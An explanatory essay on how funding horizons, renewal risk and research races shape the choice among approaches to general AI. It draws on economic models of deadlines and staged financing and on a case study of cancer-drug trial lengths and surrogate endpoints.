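# How funding horizons shape which approaches to general AI get pursued

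## Funding horizons and who pays for research on general AI

A funding horizon is the time a research project has before it must show its funders a result, earn them a return or secure more funding. A doctoral student on a four-year stipend has a horizon of about four years. A start-up that must persuade its investors again in eighteen months has an eighteen-month horizon, even if its founders describe longer-term goals.

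General AI means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work rather than a single task. Researchers disagree about how to build it, and the competing methods take very different amounts of time to produce results. Many people therefore suspect that funders who want quick returns favour whatever can soon become a product, at the expense of work on theory, new ways of learning and safety. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, blame the profit motive and quarterly earnings calls for a similar skew. They accept that companies do some long-term work, but think it "will always be hard-pressed to compete internally with more obviously monetizable projects". Their examples of neglected work are rare diseases, long-range climate adaptation and languages with little digital text. None of these is a way of building general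 AI, so more evidence is needed to show that the same pressures affect the choice between AI methods.

Industry produced 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent about as much on one laboratory, DeepMind. These figures don't measure how long the funding horizons are.

### Time, money and risk

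A lab that receives $1 billion and must show its funders a result within twelve months can rent tens of thousands of chips and train a very large model, but it cannot take up a method whose first informative experiment is three years away. A lab that receives $2 million a year for ten years, with no review until the end, can take up that method, even though it has one-fiftieth as much money in total. But it may never learn whether the method works at the size of a commercial model, because a single training run at that size would cost more than its whole budget.

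Venture capital, the business of buying shares in young companies, shows the same separation in practice. WIPO (2020), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, observes that venture investors readily put hundreds of millions of dollars, or billions, into social networks and business software. They are less likely to invest in energy, advanced materials or robotics when a company probably won't be ready for sale within the fund's ten-year life.

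How much risk a funder will accept is also separate from how long it will wait. The backers of the billion-dollar lab might accept a 95% chance of failure if they learn the result within the year. An investor in a toll road may wait thirty years for a return but accept almost no risk. A funder can therefore be both bold and impatient, and the label "short-termist" doesn't distinguish its attitude to risk from its impatience.

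A horizon also differs from a runway, which is how long an organisation can operate on the money it already has. Investors sometimes promise a large sum but release it in instalments, or tranches, as the lab reaches agreed milestones. The total may then look like five years of secure funding even though investors will decide in nine months whether to release the next instalment.

*Patient Capital* (2022), a chapter in a book on the division of work between markets and governments, argues that interest rates limit how long commercial funders can wait for a project to break even. A debt at 10 percent a year doubles in a little over seven years, while one at 3 percent takes about twenty-three, so a higher rate means a project has to break even sooner. According to the chapter, business alone cannot fund a project that would take longer than this limit, and a public body has to shelter it from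 uncertainty. This rule is easier to apply to a bridge than to research, since nobody knows when, or whether, a new way of training AI will break even.

The chapter makes an exception for investment manias, in which investors set the time limit aside and may leave useful assets behind. This exception may apply to part of the AI industry in 2026. *The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026), an essay from the venture firm NEA, describes multibillion-dollar rounds for companies that had no revenue or product, and sometimes no model.

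### Who pays, and when they can stop

The limits in this table are typical ones, and individual contracts vary a good deal.

| Funder | Usual time limit | What it looks for | When it can stop paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture funds | About ten years for the fund; often one to two years between rounds | Growth that can lead to a sale or a stock-market listing | At the next round, or before a tranche |
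| Large companies' own profits | The annual budget, or longer if managers choose | Better products, or a lead over rivals | At any budget decision |
| Stock markets | No end date, but results every quarter | Revenue, profit and cash compared with forecasts | Any trading day, when shareholders can sell |
| Lenders | The term of the loan | Interest, repayment, signed customer contracts | At refinancing, or when the borrower breaks the terms |
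| Computing suppliers | Contracts of several years | Demand for their chips or cloud services | At renewal, or after a missed payment |
| Government agencies | Three to five years for a usual US science grant | Progress, and fit with the agency's priorities | At a yearly review, sometimes in mid-grant |
| Philanthropies | The length of one grant; an endowment can wait far longer | Progress on the donor's cause | At renewal |

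A large company's own profits seem to allow the longest funding horizon, because no outsider sets a deadline. The sums are also very large. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts expected capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta at more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times the level two years earlier. Most of this pays for infrastructure such as data centres, which serve customers as well as researchers.

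But spending on that scale reduces the independence that profits give. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after paying for buildings and equipment. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the autumn's company results, puts third-quarter free cash flow at minus $33.5 billion for Amazon, minus $9.1 billion for Alphabet (Google's parent) and minus $2.1 billion for Meta, against plus $18.6 billion for Microsoft. The rating agency S&P, which follows six of the largest builders of data centres, expects negative cash flow across the group in 2026 and 2027 and a recovery only around 2029. A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on its savings or raise money from lenders and shareholders, whose time limits then start to constrain it.

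Shareholders can react within a day. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent on October 29, 2026, the worst trading day in the company's history, although revenue at its cloud division had more than doubled. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that total revenue and earnings had missed forecasts and that growth in the search business had slowed to 12 percent, when analysts expected 15. The fall may therefore reflect impatience with AI spending, disappointment with these results, or both.

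Suppliers of compute, meaning the chips and running time that AI models need, have become funders too. Radical Ventures, an investment firm with stakes in several of the labs it describes, estimates that compute accounts for well over half of a new lab's spending. It ranks the chipmaker Nvidia as a more active investor in model companies than any venture firm, and it regards guaranteed access to chips over several years as a tighter constraint than capital. If a lab spends its investment on the supplier's chips, the supplier, unlike most investors, earns revenue long before the lab has a product, which presumably makes waiting easier.

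An ordinary award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main US funder of university science, lasts three to five years and pays a few hundred thousand dollars a year, according to Klein (2026), who writes for a grant-software company. The NSF has also planned "Tech Labs", independent research organisations that would receive $10 million to $50 million a year for at least four years. The American Institute of Physics reported a related proposal from the policy analyst Caleb Watney for 25 "X-Labs" with similar budgets and seven years of support.

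A seven-year grant may not give a scientist a seven-year horizon if the funder can cancel it early. In August 2025, the White House order *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* told agencies to review discretionary grants every year for "substantial progress", write clear benchmarks into them, and revise their terms so that an agency can end a grant for convenience, for instance because its priorities have changed. The same order asks agencies to fund some recipients with longer-term, breakthrough potential. Draft rules from May 2026 would let agencies terminate grants at their own discretion. By then, courts had ruled earlier mass terminations illegal, according to Vergano's *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* (2026). Congress has since blocked the new rules, but only through December 11, 2026, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze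 Is Now Law* (2026). Under such terms, a scientist with a five-year project might sensibly plan to have something to show each year.

Philanthropies could in principle be the most patient funders, because an endowed foundation answers to no investors. In AI safety, they often fund work jointly with others. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, for example, pools money from governments, foundations and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic to fund research on making AI systems act as people intend. Its first round, in 2025, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Such a gap between funding calls can matter as much to a small research group as the length of a grant.

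### The approaches that compete for the money

Scaling large language models is the approach that most clearly brings early sales. Developers train a neural network to predict text, then train a larger one on more data with more compute, and they can sell each new model soon after training and testing it. OpenAI and Anthropic now earn tens of billions of dollars a year this way.

Several rival approaches start from a suspected limit in language models. A world model learns from video, sensor readings or interaction to predict the next state of an environment, whereas a language model predicts the next piece of text. Companies building world models may be able to sell simulations or tools for robots well before they reach general intelligence. In reinforcement learning from experience, an agent acts, receives a score and learns from it. Advocates think this can produce discoveries that human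 text does not contain. Sellable results can come early in programming or mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and later in fields where the only test is slow or expensive. Continual learning aims to produce models that keep learning while in use without losing what they already know; current models mostly stop changing once training ends. A partial success could improve an existing product, but a company has less to sell while the basic method remains unsolved.

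Approaches that put safety first offer the least to investors who want quick returns. The researcher Ilya Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 as a company with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Taken literally, that means the company will have nothing to sell until it has built one. Researchers who work on the theory of agents study what it means for a system to have goals, reason about itself or accept correction from people. They produce definitions and proofs, which may never become a product.

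These approaches overlap because developers of language models also use reinforcement learning, so an idea that is slow to develop in one camp can reach customers through another camp's product. Scaling also did not always bring early sales. According to Radical Ventures, OpenAI, founded in 2015, spent a few years on broader exploration before it committed to scaling, which was then unproven. In the seven years between OpenAI's founding and the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion. Funders backed scaling before it was the commercially safe choice, and any account that attributes its success to short horizons has to take this into consideration.

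### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong claim is that short funding horizons determine which approach to general AI leads the field. If the time limit were longer, a different approach would lead, even with the same amount of money, appetite for risk and state of the science. On this view, scaling leads because it could be sold early, and a better but slower method may have gone unfunded.

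The weak form of the claim is that short funding horizons move some money, people and compute towards work that produces results sooner, but slow approaches survive, and other causes, such as the success of scaling, may matter more.

The most direct evidence for or against the claim comes from cases where the time limit changes and little else does. Venture funds come close to this, because a fund's life is fixed at the start and the time left shrinks every year. *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* (Barrot, 2017) found that funds with more time remaining pick younger companies at an earlier stage, and that these companies later expand their patent stocks significantly more. This supports a tilt but is little evidence for the strong claim, since choosing a younger company is very different from choosing a different scientific approach.

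The behaviour of patient funders is a better test of the strong claim that scaling was chosen because of short funding horizons. If governments, foundations and companies with secure profits also back scaling whenever they can afford it, short horizons cannot explain the choice. The claim would also be weaker if supposedly impatient investors funded slow approaches, and new labs without products have raised tens of billions of dollars. But that funding counts against the claim only if the investors really wait. If a lab dropped its original research for a quick product as its next funding round approached, that would support the claim.

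Long projects also tend to differ from short ones in ways other than length. In *Long-term investors can help break VC’s short-term trap (2025)*, the Harvard economist Josh Lerner says venture investors avoid fields such as clean energy and health care partly because of the ten-year fund, but also because of heavy capital needs, lower returns, regulation and thin margins. His example is a chip factory, which may cost billions before anyone knows whether it can make working chips. He describes venture investing as largely a matter of "putting a little money in, figuring out whether something works or not" and then adding more.

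AI complicates that list, because investors have accepted capital needs in AI as large as those that deterred them from funding factories. Part of the reason may be that AI projects produce interim evidence, meaning results during a project that let a funder judge whether to continue. For example, researchers can compare a larger language model with a smaller one within months. A funder with a one-year limit may see a ten-year project with a convincing result every year as much like ten one-year projects. A fair test of either claim therefore has to compare projects of similar length that produce different amounts of interim evidence.

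## How a deadline changes which research project looks best

A funder who chooses between research projects has to weigh costs that start now against a payoff that may come years later, or never. Suppose a project costs C at the start of each year for T years. At the end it pays V with probability p, and otherwise it pays nothing. The funder's discount rate is r, so a dollar due in a year is worth 1/(1+r) dollars today. Funding survives each year with probability s. If it doesn't survive, spending stops and the funder loses any chance of the payoff. With q = s/(1+r), the project's expected value, meaning its average result over many such projects, is:

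pVq^T − C(1 + q + q^2 + … + q^(T−1))

Each additional year of waiting multiplies the expected payoff by q. Later expected costs also shrink, since the funder may never have to pay them, but the payoff shrinks the most because it comes last.

Suppose two projects each cost $10 million a year and have an even chance of success, and the discount rate is 10 percent. Project A takes two years and pays $100 million if it succeeds. Project B takes eight years and pays $400 million if it succeeds.

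| Chance that funding survives each year | Chance that it survives eight years | Value of A ($ million) | Value of B ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 22 | 35 |
| 97% | 78% | 20 | 19 |
| 90% | 43% | 15 | −4 |
| 80% | 17% | 9 | −18 |

B is the better project if funding is secure. A moves ahead once the yearly chance of cancellation reaches about 3 percent, and at about 8.5 percent B is no longer worth starting. A sensible funder facing a one-in-five chance of cancellation each year therefore drops B, although its science is as good as before.

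The survival probability and the discount rate affect the result only through q. A funder with a 10 percent discount rate and a 20 percent yearly risk of cancellation therefore ranks projects the same way as one with a 37.5 percent discount rate and no risk of cancellation. An outsider who sees a funder reject B can't tell from that choice whether the funder is impatient or expects somebody else to withdraw the money. When a government gives itself the power to end grants for convenience, it lowers s for every grant holder, however patient.

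The formula holds V fixed, though V can fall if a patent runs down during a long trial or a rival finishes first. It also assumes that good and bad projects are equally likely to be cancelled, whereas real funders consider how a project is going when they decide whether to cancel it.

### When renewal depends on visible progress

Suppose a project with a working demonstration each year has a 98 percent chance of renewal, and one with nothing to show has an 80 percent chance. Project B would be worth about $24 million if it could produce demonstrations, but without them it is worth minus $18 million. A weaker eight-year project pays only $300 million but has something to show every year. With secure funding, B is worth $35 million and the weaker project is worth $11 million. When renewal depends on demonstrations, the weaker project is worth $4 million and B, which has none, loses money. The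 discount rate is 10 percent throughout, so a funder would switch to the weaker project even if they cared just as much about the distant future as before.

Kim and Taylor (2025), in *Execution vs. Training under Endogenous Deadlines*, explain why it would be unwise for such a funder to try to avoid the problem by promising never to cancel. In their model, the funder can't see whether a researcher is working, so without a deadline, a researcher who enjoys idling on a salary could idle forever. The researcher can attack a problem directly with existing skills, which takes one breakthrough, or first acquire a better skill and then use it, which takes two. Breakthroughs arrive at random, and in the main version of the model the two routes are equally fast on average.

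Even so, a short deadline favours the direct route. If each route takes a year on average, their formulas give the direct route a 39 percent chance of success within six months and the two-step route 26 percent. Within two years, the direct route has an 86 percent chance and the two-step route 91 percent. But everyone can see when the researcher has acquired the skill, so the funder can reward it with more time. If acquiring the skill within the six months earns an extra year, the two-step route's chance rises to 58 percent, well above the direct route's 39 percent.

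The funder's best contract depends on how much the solution is worth relative to the running costs. For a low-value project, the funder sets a short deadline and asks for the direct route. For a high-value project, the funder asks for the two-step route throughout. For projects of intermediate value, the researcher starts on the two-step route and switches to the direct one if the deadline is close and the milestone hasn't been reached. A lab that drops its original research as its next funding round approaches may therefore be following its funder's best plan, so the switch is weaker evidence of short-sightedness.

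Milestones can also slow the work down. Kim (2025), in *Managing a Project by Splitting it into Pieces*, gives the example of a biotech firm that could look for a finished drug directly, or first find a promising compound and then improve it. The second path has a checkpoint but may take longer. When it takes much longer, the direct path is better for most projects. Kim and Taylor think this fits the practice of funding basic research with a single grant without stages, because basic research has a low immediate return. However, their model counts only the return to the funder, and much of the value of basic research goes to other people.

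Often only the researcher knows how the work is going. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, find that the best contract then guarantees funding up to a set date. A researcher who reports progress at that date gets a fairly short final deadline. One who reports none goes on probation, during which the funder may cancel the project at random, at a constant rate, until the researcher reports progress. This random cancellation is very close to the s in the formula, except that the funder chooses it to keep the researcher honest and working.

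A lack of early results can mislead a funder who interprets it the same way in every field. Suppose half of all projects are sound, four in five sound projects produce a demonstration by the third year, and unsound projects never produce one. After three years without a demonstration, the chance that a project is sound has fallen from one half to one sixth, and stopping it is probably right. But if a method can't produce a demonstration before year seven even when it is sound, the chance after three years is still one half. A funder who learned from the first kind of project to stop after three years without a demonstration, and applies that rule to the second kind, will cancel good work. Theoretical work on agents seems especially vulnerable to this mistake.

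A demonstration can also mislead because researchers who know their money depends on it may polish it instead of solving the problem, much as company managers can boost current earnings at the expense of later ones. Longer funding would not necessarily reduce total deception. *Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing* (2015) finds that total manipulation may be higher or lower with two rounds of short-term finance than with a single long-term arrangement.

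Better-informed funders may help long projects more than longer contracts do. In von Thadden's *Long-Term Contracts, Short-Term Investment and Monitoring* (1995), firms avoid profitable long projects because they fear that outside investors will end them early. Even long-term contracts can fail to make such projects possible when the firm knows more than its investors. Investors who monitor the firm can overcome this bias toward short projects. By this reasoning, an investor who can judge an unfinished AI method before it yields a product can fund it for longer than an equally patient investor who can't.

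### How one firm's short project affects another's

Firms that shorten their projects can make long projects harder for other firms to fund. *Maturity Rationing and Collective Short-Termism* (Milbradt and Oehmke, 2014) models firms that each borrow $1 for projects of different lengths. Some projects turn out to be safe and others risky. Longer risky projects are more likely to fail, but they pay enough more when they succeed that long and short projects are worth the same on average. Lenders can't verify how large a success was, so a firm with a huge success can pretend it had an ordinary one, and the lender can never collect more than the ordinary payoff.

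This limits how long a project lenders will finance. If half the projects are safe, the ordinary payoff is $1.50 and risky projects fail at a constant rate of 10 percent a year, lenders break even on projects of up to about eleven years. Firms with longer projects can't borrow for them, so some rush the work or find a shorter, inferior project. Lenders can't tell these from projects that were short to begin with. If the rushed and inferior projects lower the average success rate by a tenth, the limit falls to about seven years, which pushes more firms into shorter projects and lowers the limit again. In the model, this cycle can shut down lending altogether.

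The model concerns debt, so it fits the lenders who finance data centres better than the investors in new AI labs, who mostly buy shares and therefore get part of the gains from a huge success. Milbradt and Oehmke leave measuring these spillovers to future work, so the spiral is a possible but not established cause of short projects.

### Racing against rivals

A firm with secure money and patient owners may still hurry because a competitor could get there first. In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) find that competition distorts research in two ways. Firms race towards easy but less valuable inventions, and they choose difficult ones where they can keep more of the value to society. Research can therefore become too cautious or too radical. Patents and prizes may not correct this, because they reward only what somebody has invented, while a good policy would have to account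 for the inventions that firms passed over. Another version of the abstract, reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), adds that policies that ignore those inventions may even leave society worse off than no policy.

In a later paper, *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022) apply the idea to a choice between a quick project and a slow one. They imagine an epidemic in which firms can work on a vaccine worth 10 or an easier drug worth 6. Whichever comes second loses half its value, since the first has already met part of the need. Society gains 13 if the vaccine comes first (10 plus 3) and 11 if the drug does (6 plus 5). To isolate the effect of rivalry, they assume that firms keep the full social value of their inventions, can switch projects freely and make discoveries twice as fast with twice the effort.

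Suppose the drug is twice as easy to invent. For each unit of effort, a firm then expects to earn 12 from the drug for every 10 from the vaccine. A single firm would also consider what it can earn from the second invention. But with twenty firms, each has only a one-in-twenty chance of making the second invention, so each cares mostly about being the first to invent either one. In the model, the incentive to choose the quick project grows in proportion to the number of rivals. With enough firms, though, it would be better for society if they started with the more valuable project, because so many teams could finish either one quickly.

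A field can therefore become more short-term as it becomes more lucrative, because larger prizes attract more entrants. General research subsidies make this worse by attracting still more. Even non-profits that enter to work on the slow project may push commercial firms towards quick ones. Bryan and colleagues instead recommend subsidising only the difficult project, joint ventures between rivals, or a buyer's promise to pay the vaccine's original value even if a drug arrives first.

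They tested the idea on the first six months of Covid-19, before large government subsidies for vaccines began. Vaccines made up 46 percent of the Covid treatments that firms started developing before March 11, 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and 19 percent of those they started afterwards. Firms kept starting vaccine projects at about the same rate, but they started far more projects on other drugs, many of which already existed. Inexperience explains only part of the change, because the share choosing a vaccine also fell, from 76 to 51 percent, among firms that had worked on both vaccines and infectious diseases.

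Bryan and colleagues then estimated that 74 percent more firms would have worked on vaccines if a planner had directed them for the good of society. Most of that gap arose because firms expected to keep only part of a vaccine's social value, and just 10.2 percent remained when the model let them keep all of it. Rivalry also shifted research towards quick projects, but in this case it mattered much less than the difference between private and social returns. The same may hold for AI safety research, whose benefits go largely to people who don't pay for it. Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that AI companies underinvest in safety research because it has large upfront costs and helps their competitors, and that a race for market share unbalances their research further. The argument rests on economic theory, and Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, uses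 it to support compulsory insurance.

Rivalry can also draw too many researchers to the more valuable project. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) assume a fixed number of researchers who reduce each other's chances of success when they work on the same problem. In one version of their example, a researcher working alone has a 37.5 percent chance of solving a problem, and two working on the same problem have a combined chance of only 50 percent. If one problem is worth 30 and another 15, two researchers working on the first can each expect 7.5. Either would expect only about 5.6 from moving to the second, so both stay. Together they expect to produce 15, but they would produce almost 17 if they split up. The second researcher on the first problem adds only 3.75 to the expected total, and the other 3.75 of that researcher's return comes out of what the first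 would have earned alone.

Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that researchers crowd into "hot" areas, where the expected return for each researcher is highest. An area can be hot because its problems are valuable or because they are easy. In a simple version of the model, the best allocation produces up to about 20 percent more value than competition does, and the loss from competition can be far larger when researchers move from problem to problem. Competitors also solve the best problems too soon, because they gain nothing by leaving a good problem for others, whereas a planner would take into account that the problem keeps its value if it waits.

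These models differ on which projects researchers crowd into because they make different assumptions. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that their result may not arise in Bryan and Lemus's model, where researchers lose nothing by switching projects and never duplicate each other's work, so it is best for everyone to work on the most valuable project first. AI labs do duplicate work, since several train similar models at great expense. Under both models, one would expect researchers to crowd into scaling if it offers the best return for the effort. Neither model can show whether a slower method would have been better, because both assume that the value and difficulty of every project are known.

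Rivalry also affects when firms release their results. *Research Races* (Llambias and Murphy, 2026) models two firms that can make small improvements or pursue a radical innovation in two stages. When release is cheap, a firm tends to release the first stage early to get ahead of its rival. The rival can then build on it, but if the second stage is worth little by itself, both may stop there. A higher cost of release, such as a patent fee, can keep firms working until they have finished both stages. But when the full innovation is valuable enough, early release helps because it lets the slower firm catch up and continue the work. Software costs little to release, so AI labs would seem to have the same incentive to release early, though the later stages of general AI may be valuable enough to keep them working.

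Haste can lower the quality of research even when nobody changes projects. In structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules such as proteins, *Competition and Quality in Science* found that researchers did poorer work on the more competitive projects.

### The case for short deadlines

Unlike the random cancellation in the formula, a review that stops failing projects can raise a project's value. Suppose a test after two years could show for certain whether project B will succeed. The funder would save the last six years of spending half the time, and with otherwise secure funding B's value would rise from $35 million to $54 million. Venture investors pay for the same option to abandon a project when they finance a company in rounds. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* gives the prototype as a typical test, since it lets a financier learn about a project's quality before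 paying for all of it.

A test that catches every failure still makes B more valuable if it wrongly rejects fewer than about 27 percent of sound projects. Above that level, the funder would do better to commit to all eight years regardless of the test result. Grants that tolerate early failure make most sense for research where first results are this unreliable.

Short contracts may also make people work harder. In *Building Reputation for Contract Renewal*, Iossa and Rey (2009) model contractors who want to impress whoever decides on renewal, and find that performance improves as a contract nears its end. In their model, short contracts can be best even when the contractor's investments have long-lasting effects, which is when most people would recommend a long contract. This reasoning assumes the funder can observe performance, so it applies better to running a laboratory's computers than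 to developing a new theory of learning.

Short projects also free people and money for the next attempt. The opening comparison of A and B assumed that the funder could do only one project and that the team did nothing after A ended. If another project as good as A is available every two years, four of them in a row are worth about $68 million with secure funding, nearly twice as much as B. Even two in a row are worth about $41 million. The funder also gets four results in eight years instead of one, and can use each to choose the next project. A perfectly patient funder would then prefer the short projects.

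Scaling language models has looked rather like such a series, because each model's results helped developers decide what to train next. B is the better choice for a patient funder only if good short projects run out, or if no series of short projects can reach the result that B would reach in eight years.

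## Cancer drugs: how slow trials affect research investment

Some of the best measurements of how waiting time affects research investment come from cancer medicine. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) asked why companies develop many drugs for patients close to death and so few to prevent cancer or treat it early. In the previous five years, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved eight new lung cancer drugs, all for patients with the most advanced form. Avastin, for example, extended typical survival from 10.3 to 12.3 months. The FDA had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer.

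Neglect of slow projects is hard to measure, because nobody can observe how long an undeveloped drug would have taken to test. Researchers can estimate this for cancer drugs because doctors classify patients by the organ affected and the stage of the disease, and each group's usual survival time predicts how long a trial for those patients would take.

### Why survival sets the length of a trial

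To win approval, a company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer. A difference between the treated and untreated groups appears soon if most patients die within a year, but may take many years to appear if most live for a decade. In one prostate cancer trial published in 2011, the patients' cancer had spread to distant parts of the body. Researchers followed them for a median of 12.8 months and found that treatment extended life by 3.9 months. The whole trial took three years. Another trial published that year, in patients whose cancer had not spread, needed a median of 9.1 years of follow-up and took 18 years in all. A biotech company paid for the short trial, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

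A product's commercialisation lag is the time between its invention and its first sale. A long lag can deter a company from investing, either because the company is more impatient than society or because its patent runs out. US patents last 20 years from filing, and drug companies almost always file before trials in patients begin, since a rival might otherwise patent the drug first. An 18-year trial would leave about two years of protected sales.

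Budish and colleagues separate these causes with a model that compares the years in which a company earns monopoly profits with all the years in which the drug is useful. Both totals give less weight to later years. Society also prefers to have a drug sooner, so a long lag reduces both totals. The company's choices become distorted only if its share of the useful years shrinks as the lag grows. With a 20-year patent and a lag of t years, that share is:

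(1 − δ)/(1 − ηδ) × (η^t − η^20 × δ^(20−t))

Here δ is the weight society gives to each year compared with the year before, allowing for the chance that a better drug replaces this one. The value of η reflects the company's extra impatience, and is 1 for a patient company and lower for an impatient one. The table sets δ to 0.95, and η to 0.95 for an impatient company.

| Company and patent | Share with a 3-year lag | Share with a 15-year lag |
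|---|---|---|
| Patient, 20-year patent from invention | 58% | 23% |
| Impatient, patent that never expires | 44% | 24% |
| Impatient, 20-year patent from invention | 36% | 10% |
| Patient, 17-year patent from first sale | 58% | 58% |

Even a perfectly patient company would therefore neglect long trials under the current patent system. Budish and colleagues say they can't tell from their evidence which of the two causes matters more.

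### Fewer trials for patients who live longer

They matched a National Cancer Institute register of trials from 1973 to 2011 with records of how long patients survived.

| Stage of cancer | Patients alive after five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (returned after treatment) | Not measured, but generally few | 17,679 |
| Metastatic | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Regional (spread nearby) | About 50% | 10,404 |
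| Localised | About 70% | 6,083 |
| In situ (not yet invasive) | Not measured, but nearly all | 152 |
| Prevention | Does not apply | 523 |

Budish and colleagues then divided patients into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer. Groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 8.7 percent fewer trials, or about 11 percent fewer after adjusting for the number of patients. The pattern also appeared between stages of the same cancer. It persisted when they excluded the metastatic groups, so a special interest in dying patients doesn't fully explain it.

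But this is only a correlation. Early cancers might offer researchers fewer promising ideas, or patients with little time left might be willing to pay more for treatment. *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* (2018) also reports contrary evidence from the least developed countries, where companies mostly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer. For three of these cancers, most patients survive at least five years. However, all four are common, and the comparison is between organs rather than between early and late stages.

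### The test using blood cancers

Leukaemias and lymphomas provide a better answer to these objections. The FDA has long accepted surrogate endpoints for these blood cancers, meaning early measurements that stand in for the final outcome. Doctors can count blood cells and examine bone marrow to see whether a treatment is working, instead of waiting to learn how long patients live. Among the approvals that Budish and colleagues could check, 92 percent of those for blood cancers relied on surrogate endpoints, compared with 53 percent for other cancers.

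The number of trials for blood cancers rises with survival, so a lack of ideas or customers probably does not explain why other cancers have a shortage of trials for patients with good prospects. At a given survival rate, blood cancers have 112 percent more trials than other cancers. Adjusting for the number of patients reduces the gap to about 78 percent, and adjusting for the years of life lost to each cancer reduces it to about 59 percent.

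Among the deadliest cancers, blood cancers and other cancers attract similar numbers of trials. Blood cancers attract more only where a surrogate endpoint saves a lot of time. If they were simply easier to study, they should attract more trials at every survival rate. A scientific advantage confined to the less deadly blood cancers could still produce this pattern, but it would have to match the time saved rather closely. From the same comparison, Budish and colleagues estimate that each year cut from the commercialisation lag raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent.

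### Public funders also prefer short trials

The blood cancer test shows that waiting time affects investment, but some preference for quick projects is reasonable, so Budish and colleagues used publicly funded trials as a benchmark. For each 10-point rise in the five-year survival rate, the number of public trials fell by 8.6 percent and the number of private trials by 13.0 percent. The private decline was about 1.5 times as steep as the public one. Budish and colleagues call this a 35 percent difference because they divide the 4.4-point gap by the private figure. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all were public.

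About two-thirds of the private decline therefore also appears among funders that don't depend on patents or shareholders. Even if public agencies chose well and companies adopted their priorities, most of the tilt towards late-stage cancer would remain. But the agencies are an imperfect benchmark. They may support long trials to make up for companies' neglect, which would exaggerate the difference between public and private funding. They may also follow companies' choices, because many public trials test new uses for existing drugs, and that would hide part of the difference.

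Time may not explain all of the difference. Companies may also keep less of the value of early treatment and prevention, much as they expected to keep only part of the value of a Covid vaccine. For example, no company would pay for a large trial of exercise against heart disease, because it couldn't charge people for exercising.

The history of cancer prevention is consistent with the idea that long trials discourage private investment, though it covers only six products. Of the six that the FDA had approved, four relied on surrogates, and public money largely paid for the trials of the other two. Makers of cervical cancer vaccines could show that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease, without waiting for cancers to develop. Tamoxifen was already sold to treat breast cancer when a publicly funded trial supported using it for prevention. Williams told MIT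 News that the finding "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong", given their incentives.

### What the delay may cost

Between 1973 and 2003, five-year survival improved for both deadly and less deadly blood cancers, but among other cancers it improved mostly for the deadly ones. Budish and colleagues used the trend in blood cancers to predict how many patients with other cancers would have survived if trials for those cancers had been equally short. On average, their five-year survival would have been 13.2 percentage points higher. In the data, a rise in five-year survival from 0 to 100 percent corresponds to 8.1 more years of life, so the average gain is about 1.07 years per patient. Across all Americans diagnosed in 2003, weighted by type and stage of cancer, the total is about 890,000 years of life. At $100,000 a year, those lost years are worth $89 billion, with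 a 95 percent confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion.

This figure doesn't measure the harm done by impatience or patents, because shorter trials would save lives even if companies made perfect choices. It is also based on the assumptions that trial length explains the whole difference in progress and that other cancers could have surrogates as good as those for blood cancers.

### Three remedies

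Surrogate endpoints address both causes, since a shorter trial brings revenue sooner and uses up less of the patent term. They also get useful drugs to patients earlier, which would be worthwhile even if slow trials didn't distort research investment.

One patent reform would start a drug's period of protection at its first sale. Budish and colleagues go further and argue that drugs with longer trials should get more years of protection once they reach the market. A company accepts a long trial only for an unusually profitable drug, so the long-trial drugs it narrowly rejects also tend to be valuable. The high prices that come with extra protection also arrive later and apply to fewer drugs. US law already does some of this. A 1984 act restores half a year of patent life for each year in trials, up to five years, and a 2010 act gives some biological drugs 12 years of exclusive sales from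 approval. However, patent reform does not make companies less impatient for returns.

Targeted subsidies can work whichever cause is responsible. By similar reasoning, they should be larger for projects with longer lags, such as prevention, as long as the benefits exceed the economic cost of raising taxes to fund them.

Budish and colleagues see particular promise in public research to find and test new surrogates. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, identified high blood pressure and high LDL cholesterol as major risks for heart disease. Later trials helped confirm these as surrogates, and companies then won approval for statins and other heart drugs by showing that the drugs lowered one or the other. A single company has little reason to pay for such work, because its competitors can use the results too. Regulators can also be slow to accept a surrogate.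 *Proxy Praxis* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes an effort that began in 2013 to have bone density accepted for osteoporosis drugs. The FDA agreed only in December 2025, although earlier trials had produced the data.

### When surrogates fail

The model's case for surrogates assumes that they track the final outcome perfectly. Under the accelerated approval programme, which began in 1992, the FDA requires only that a surrogate be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", as AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) explains. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial.

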